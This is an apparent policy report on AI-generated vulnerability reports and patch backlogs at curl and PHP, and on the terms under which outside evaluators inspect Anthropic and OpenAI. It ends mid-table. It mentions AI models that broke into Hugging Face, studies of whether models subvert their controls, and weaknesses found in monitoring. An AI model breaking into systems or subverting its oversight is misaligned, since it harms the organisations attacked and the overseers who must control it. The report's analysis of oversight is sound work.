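In 2025 curl's main problem was reports of flaws that did not exist. By early July only about 5% of submissions described a real vulnerability, according to coclaw. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg tried a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, who could return under new names, and tried public shaming, which helped only a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

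The reports then improved sharply, but their number kept growing. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, April 2026) reports about twice as many submissions as in 2025, with 15% to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher rate than before AI-written reports became common. Ending the payments may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but better models are probably the larger cause, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll they were seeing the same change.

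Anthropic's November batch is an example of reports that are good by current standards but can still be a burden. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, had enrolled the project in Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, which sends AI-written reports without human review. The first email announced 45 vulnerabilities. After about two weeks of work, the team had confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was the report that had the problem backwards.

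91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure. Stenberg concludes that the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. He also says that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, such as those triggered by a combination of settings that no real application would use.

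curl has responded by doing more of the work in public. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public entries in its issue tracker, where anyone can comment on the rating or offer a patch. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws before a fix comes out. The team accepted the risk because it felt close to its limit, and because more than 90% of past submissions were below high severity. Other projects may not be able to copy this. curl has not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023, so it gives away less than a project with more dangerous ones would.

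### Anthropic's public ledger

curl is one of 680 open-source projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, many of them found through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
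| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted fewer repairs than Anthropic did. He used the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found 217 entries marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that runs its own AI scanner, compared the two figures and found that Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. By these counts, maintainers had repaired either 4% or 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The higher figure, though still low, seems closer to the truth.

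The share marked as fixed should rise, since many of the reports were recent. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the ledger gained 4,613 entries between September and November, while only 15 more were marked as fixed.

VulnCheck's criticism of the findings themselves is weaker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the growth in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 mainly shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice. Garrity instead takes the growth as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first.

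Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real, given curl's experience. Anthropic's figure includes duplicates, as well as genuine bugs that the maintainers may never fix because they don't consider them security problems. By a similarly generous standard, curl's figure is 91%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a vulnerability, and the maintainers know better how people use their software. The 94.2% also doesn't cover findings that the firms did not review, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check.

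AI-assigned severity ratings can also be too high. KIberblick reports an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The gap may be inexact because maintainers rate only some of the findings, but curl's experience also suggests that AI overstates severity.

Developers keep up with repairs better when the finder checks each flaw first or owns the software. KIberblick says developers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported after checking each one, though its programme is tiny. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Microsoft, which also uses the model, told customers to expect its security updates to keep growing.

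The public catalogue of vulnerabilities is also growing quickly. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, and The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability* (2026) quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin as saying that the total reached 100,000 in the first 322 days of the year. The first 100,000 had taken more than 18 years. Attackers seem to exploit few of the new flaws. VulnCheck knows of two that have been exploited among the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. It treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if maintainers repaired the worst flaws before attackers learned of them.

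### The PHP emergency

In August 2026, researchers at the security companies Wiz and Calif, working with OpenAI, found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP's makers had to release a fix in October, as it was becoming impossible to keep secret. The timeline below combines Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account, with Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

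| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate online, without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the fix and moves its release forward a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its working attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
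| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases patched versions early |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the official fix |

Moving the release forward shortened the period in which attackers knew about the flaws and nobody could install a fix. It also gave website owners less than 19 hours' notice. Some, including French public bodies and the University of Vienna, took their sites offline until they could patch them. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that attempted attacks rose from thousands in the ten hours before the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later to millions.

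About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, because the flaws were much harder to exploit on a real server than in a demonstration. Most of the systems known to have been compromised were firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the security company Dream traced 25 compromised servers to one group, which could gain lasting control of a machine in under 15 minutes.

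Retesting was also difficult because outside scans could not reliably show whether the fix was in place. Many servers hid their version number or reported a misleading one. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that no longer receive official fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

The longer delay came before the leaks, which got most of the attention. Tom's Hardware reports that somebody discovered the underlying memory problem in 2024, and that work on it "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". In The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director and only full-time employee, says that PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of contributors has not doubled. More people to make repairs might have prevented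 the emergency, but another report of the same problem probably would not have.

### Whether to look for fewer flaws

If repairs are the bottleneck, it can make sense to test less than the tools allow. Suppose a project receives 100 genuine reports, five of them serious, and can repair 20 before the next release. If it takes them in order of arrival, it will repair one serious flaw on average. If it sorts them first, it can repair all five, but sorting at half an hour per report takes 50 hours that the maintainers could have used for repairs. Extra findings help only when someone can pick out the serious ones quickly, and AI severity ratings are not yet good enough for that. Techzine reports that some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down.

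A long list of known, unrepaired flaws is also dangerous because anyone who steals it can use the flaws in attacks. Shorter deadlines add to the problem. Nearly 1,500 of Anthropic's reports had no reply by November, and under the 2027 policy Anthropic could publish flaws like these before anyone has fixed them. Reports from the OSS Scanner have no mandatory deadline until Anthropic has validated them, which somewhat reduces the time pressure.

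Attackers can run the same tools and will not wait for maintainers to catch up. Some evidence suggests that different people find the same flaws. The curl project receives detailed duplicate reports from separate people, and VulnCheck found that another company, AISLE, had discovered and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. The Blaze reported that Depthfirst used AI in November to find another critical flaw in PHP, a month after the emergency. The attack on Amazon's decoy server is more ambiguous evidence, because the attacker may have had leaked information.

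This reply is convincing for serious flaws that current tools find easily. It is much less convincing for flaws that appear only under strange combinations of settings, which make up a lot of curl's workload, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that no real application exposes. The reply also depends on findings leading to repairs, and most of the flaws Anthropic reported have not been repaired yet.

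A company testing its own software can therefore search new code as widely as it likes before release, when no users are exposed and the developers still remember what they wrote. For older code, it should probably stop widening the search once it is confirming serious flaws faster than it can repair them. Outside testers can help most by sending fewer, better reports, each with a working exploit, a short explanation and a patch that a person has read. Companies that depend on the software can also pay for maintainers' time, which both Stenberg and Barron ask for.

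## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators have to negotiate with a leading AI company for access to its unreleased models, its training records or the monitors that watch its agents. They need no such agreement to test curl or PHP, because anyone can download that software, attack it and report the result.

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. To examine those things, evaluators need to work inside the company.

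In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, each promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". By mid-November both companies had signed agreements with very different terms.

### Six questions about an agreement

It is hard to check whether an evaluator is independent, but easier to check the terms it works under. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, lists what evaluators should disclose, including who they are, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Six questions cover most of what matters:

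- Who selects the evaluator? A developer can pick one that it expects to be lenient and drop one that was harsh.
- Who pays? An evaluator that lives on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy.
- What may it inspect? It can't report a problem in a model or a record that it never sees.
- Whom may it interview? Employees often know of problems that nobody has written down.
- Who may delay or cut its report? This power can protect a real secret or hide an embarrassing finding.
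- May it disclose the cuts? If not, readers can't tell a complete report from one that has lost its main evidence.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

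| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Anthropic can require redactions but can't block the report | – |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Same as the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that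 Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment.

Anthropic can make METR remove information only if it falls into narrow categories that they defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. This discourages Anthropic from demanding unreasonable cuts.

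SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some caution makes sense because a careless report could help someone build a weapon, but redacting the dangerous details would prevent that. Requiring approval also lets Anthropic hold back unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

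Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Many details of that arrangement are still open. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, while the two sides build a working relationship.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with a different subject. OpenAI's protocols let the company redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

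Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, the controls on them, or the alignment or controls of later models. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can examine relevant code and data, and question unfinished versions of a model. This access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to, though they can suggest others.

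The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo has to find it in the logs, which may fall outside the agreed scope. If that fails, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over Apollo's most informative source.

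METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

In a six-week pilot, Transluce's task is to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's and says it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted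 findings.

However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model of this kind. The committee would learn of a problem in such a model, but Transluce could not tell the public.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work could well make models safer, but it is not much of an outside check, because Goodfire will be helping to improve the training it monitors.

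The next table applies the questions to four arrangements. In each case, the developer chose or accepted the evaluator. The last column describes an earlier exercise at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI supplies computing and tools | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | METR takes no money from AI companies |
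| What may it inspect? | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Internal code and documentation |
| Whom may it interview? | Anthropic's staff | Employees OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Some technical staff |
| Who may cut its report? | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for non-public information | OpenAI, for sensitive information |
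| May it disclose the cuts? | Yes, and it can criticise them | Yes, with their effect on its conclusions | Yes, if they affect its conclusions | No |

### Two visits in the summer

The exercise in the last column ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company says it has since fixed them.

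The two organisations could not independently disclose redactions, so readers of the summary could not judge what was missing. Both organisations said they expected more openness in future, and the November agreements with Apollo and Transluce provide it.

METR and Redwood also visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, so a report based on the planned two days would have relied on the incomplete set.

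They also had far more material than they had the time and people to read, which limited how useful their access was. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report as saying that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Payment and other kinds of dependence

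METR takes no funding from Anthropic or any other AI company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. However, AI companies have given it model access and computing credits.

Anthropic has taken another approach with Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement describes pooled or government funding as better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their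 confidence that AI is safe.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions.

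Personal ties matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The field is small, and people who know enough to evaluate a leading model have often worked with those who build one. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take these ties into account.

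Apollo's independence is also weakened by its past work with OpenAI on how to test training methods meant to prevent the behaviour it will now look for. That experience should make Apollo a better assessor, but it may find it harder to notice faults in an approach it helped develop.

### The main objections and the replies

Most of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerns interviews and internal discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.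 Such an employee therefore can't report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI learning of the contact.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that its assessors can use some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems.

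Both companies reasonably fear exposing trade secrets. The people who know a company's most valuable training methods are often the same people who understand its risks, and evaluators may later work for a rival. According to The Indian Express, the negotiators discussed possible safeguards, including having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR already restricts information internally by assigning it to six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026), and its team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who are collaborating with Anthropic on other projects.

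This fear justifies redactions and confidentiality agreements, but it is a weaker reason to let a developer choose the interviewees, because the assessors already see confidential code and training data. If OpenAI trusts them with that, it could also let employees approach them freely and rely on its right to redact.

OpenAI also replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. There are no official ones, but there are several detailed proposals. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October, METR proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators test specific safety claims and publish the results. Transluce will document its conditions using a standard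 from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators have an interest in more access, so a developer need not accept every demand, but it could explain which ones it rejected and why.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms. Some variation makes sense because the assessors are studying different things. Uneven rules on interviews and publication are harder to defend because they make the findings hard for outsiders to compare.

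Both companies also choose their outside evaluators. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI review each member of its team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a neutral body could apply the same checks without an incentive to exclude a troublesome researcher.

Others doubt that METR's team at Anthropic is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have asked for. Both could be right, since six people can probably investigate a few important questions well but can't give an opinion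 on everything the company does. The team is still large by recent standards. Apollo's pilot amounts to about two years of one person's work, and the summer exercise at OpenAI to about six weeks.

The terms can also improve under pressure. The Indian Express, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that METR could publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic disputes that it sought such control in all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

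It is less clear whether OpenAI's terms will improve. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent Apollo from reaching a conclusion about either the models or the safeguards. The right to disclose limits is already proving useful, because readers of Apollo's reports will know that a lack of findings doesn't mean there were no problems.

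### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

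The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety. thezvi writes that all three were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face.

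Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presents the dismissals as evidence that letting AI companies police themselves is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and has a clear position in the dispute. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. They may have broken one while doing what an embedded assessment requires of employees.

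Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. OpenAI's new process for approving interviews and confirming statements could help by clarifying the rules, since an employee who follows it should be safe. But it also lets the company know who spoke to whom. All three researchers have criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had promised so much more, and says nobody had a good answer.

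### What METR learned from confidential evidence

METR's reviews for Anthropic show how access can change a conclusion. Most of them came before the October agreement, when METR had less access than it does now. In March 2026, Anthropic let METR read the complete version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in the public version, including how much they covered and whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good. This gave readers some independent evidence about the text they could not see.

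In May METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence it used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated one. An outside review can therefore improve a company's account of its risks as well as judge it.

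On 20 October, METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

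Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but been wrong about the reason for it. The reason matters because limited capability offers less protection as models get stronger, while good monitoring might continue to work. METR also said it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement with Anthropic is much weaker than a certificate of safety.

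In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write before answering. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the report, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is useful to readers who can't see the redacted material. METR and Redwood could not make an equivalent statement about their summer exercise at OpenAI.

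### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 can be used to compare these arrangements. The levels differ mainly in how much auditors can verify themselves rather than take on trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They wrote before any of the autumn agreements, so the placements in the last column are this report's judgement.

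| Level | What the auditors can do | Arrangements at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company tells them | SecureBio at Anthropic; Apollo, Transluce and METR at OpenAI |
| 2 | Examine the company's practices as well as its systems, and check more of its statements against internal evidence | METR at Anthropic, in part |
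| 3 | Verify most important claims without relying on the company's word | None |
| 4 | Verify claims continuously, even if the company tries to deceive them | None |

Apollo has a larger team and more time at OpenAI than the usual pre-release evaluator, and it will examine training and internal use as well as finished models. These are features of the second level. But OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview and sets the models and periods it may examine, so Apollo can't pursue a problem beyond those limits. Transluce's shorter pilot fits more clearly at the first level. The table omits Goodfire because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, not to verify a claim for outsiders.

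METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the second level. The team is there continuously, can check Anthropic's statements against internal records and can talk to staff without being limited to an approved list. But it concentrates on certain risks, cannot normally see the architecture and is very small for a company-wide audit. It hasn't yet published an assessment based on a long period of this access, so the terms mainly show what it could do.

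None of the arrangements reaches the third or fourth level, because each evaluator depends on the company for accounts, equipment and records. If a company kept an incriminating log on a system that evaluators didn't know about, they would probably never find it. The researchers noticed the gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts. There is no sign that OpenAI created those gaps deliberately, but a company that wanted to hide data could do it more carefully.

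### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Like an AI developer, a bank understands its risks better than any outsider can, and an examiner who works there can notice trouble early.

The biggest difference between bank examiners and METR is authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it, which seems right, although ending the arrangement after such a public announcement would be embarrassing. Banks often pay fees that support their regulator, but they don't choose their examiners or negotiate what the examiners may see.

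METR is in a better position to publish than bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential because the regulator can act on them without telling the public. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends almost entirely on what it publishes. Cutting the evidence for a finding therefore does more damage to a METR report than to a regulator's.

Financial auditing is a closer model for Accenture's role, since companies pay the accountants who check their books. The weakness is that an auditor who upsets a client may lose the fee. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States added safeguards. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors now hires and oversees the auditor, the law bars the auditor from selling the client many other services, and a public board inspects auditors' work.

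Transluce's agreement is a little like an audit, since Transluce gives its unredacted findings to a board committee as well as to the managers whose work it assesses. But OpenAI still decides on staff, access and redactions. Audits also rest on detailed accounting rules that apply to every company, whereas an AI evaluator and a developer must first agree on what they are testing.

Experimental evidence suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and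 had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the change in payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

A central fund for AI evaluation could work similarly. Developers would pay into it, and someone else would assign the evaluators, who could then hire more people without depending on any one company's goodwill. The fund would not solve the problem of access, because an AI developer that falls out with its evaluator can usually stop inviting evaluators altogether. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must find another, because the law requires an audit.

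## Which laws, standards and contracts require a test

Few laws require AI developers to accept outside testers, but banks and businesses that handle payment cards have had to arrange tests for years. Their rules apply no matter who wrote the code, so they cover AI-written software too. The rules can be compared by what triggers a test, what the testers must examine, who may test and who sees the result.

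### Rules that apply whoever wrote the code

| Rule | What triggers it | What must be tested | Who may test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card standard (PCI DSS) | Handling card data: every 12 months and after significant changes | Networks and applications that could expose card data | Qualified insiders or outsiders with organisational independence | The company and whoever assesses its compliance |
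| EU financial rules (DORA), ordinary tests | Being a financial firm, unless it is very small: every year | Systems behind critical or important functions | Independent insiders or outsiders | The firm, and supervisors who ask for evidence |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Selection by an authority: normally every three years | Live systems behind several or all critical functions | Outsiders, or insiders within limits | The firm and the authority |
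| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Selling a digital product in the EU | The product and the maker's processes | The maker, or an outside body for riskier products | The maker, any outside body and market regulators |

The card standard is a private rule that card companies impose through contracts. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024) requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network. The company must then fix the exploitable flaws and repeat the test to confirm the fixes. The testers must be organisationally independent of what they test, but they don't have to come from another firm or hold a particular certificate. The second security engineer in the earlier example with 40 services would probably qualify.

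An AI tester working alone probably would not meet PCI DSS's penetration testing requirement. The standard describes penetration testing as "a highly manual process" that aims to simulate attacks by a "competent manual attacker". This wording may change. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the council that writes the standard asked for comments on it in June and July 2026.

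The council's guidance also says a test that finds nothing usually reflects the tester's shortcomings rather than good security. That seems too harsh for a system that skilled people attack every month, but it is a useful warning to a company that buys the cheapest test.

The yearly schedule fits AI-written code badly. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 proposed changes a month, or, at that rate, about 84,000 between annual tests. A significant change should trigger an extra test, but many small changes could add up to a very different program without any one seeming significant.

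### Threat-led tests of banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires large financial firms to undergo a stricter test, called a threat-led penetration test. The testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to target the firm and attack the live systems that customers use.

An authority decides which firms must be tested. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), it starts with banks important to the whole financial system and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. It can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test.

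The firm proposes which functions to test, and the authority must approve the list. An outside company then researches likely attackers, and the firm chooses at least three scenarios. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, far longer than most penetration tests. The firm's defenders don't know about it, unlike the IT staff in the ARTEMIS study, who knew about theirs.

A firm can use its own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but every third test must use outsiders. If the firm is tested every three years, outsiders might attack it only once in nine years. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement by adding a consultant to its own team. The most significant banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outsiders every time.

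An outside team normally needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group for the previous 12 months. These rules are clearly written for human testers, so an AI tester couldn't replace the team, though the team could use one as a tool.

Afterwards, the authority receives a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the flaws. It issues a certificate that the test followed the rules, which does not mean that the bank is secure. These provisions give customers no right to see the findings. Supervisors also want evidence from ordinary tests. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, lists test plans, detailed reports and proof that the firm has fixed the flaws.

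### Self-assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software, as well as software sold on its own. Its main duties apply to products that go on the market from 11 December 2027, according to *FAQs on the CRA*.

The European Union's *Article 32 Conformity assessment procedures for products with digital elements* (2024) sets out who must check what:

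| Type of product | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
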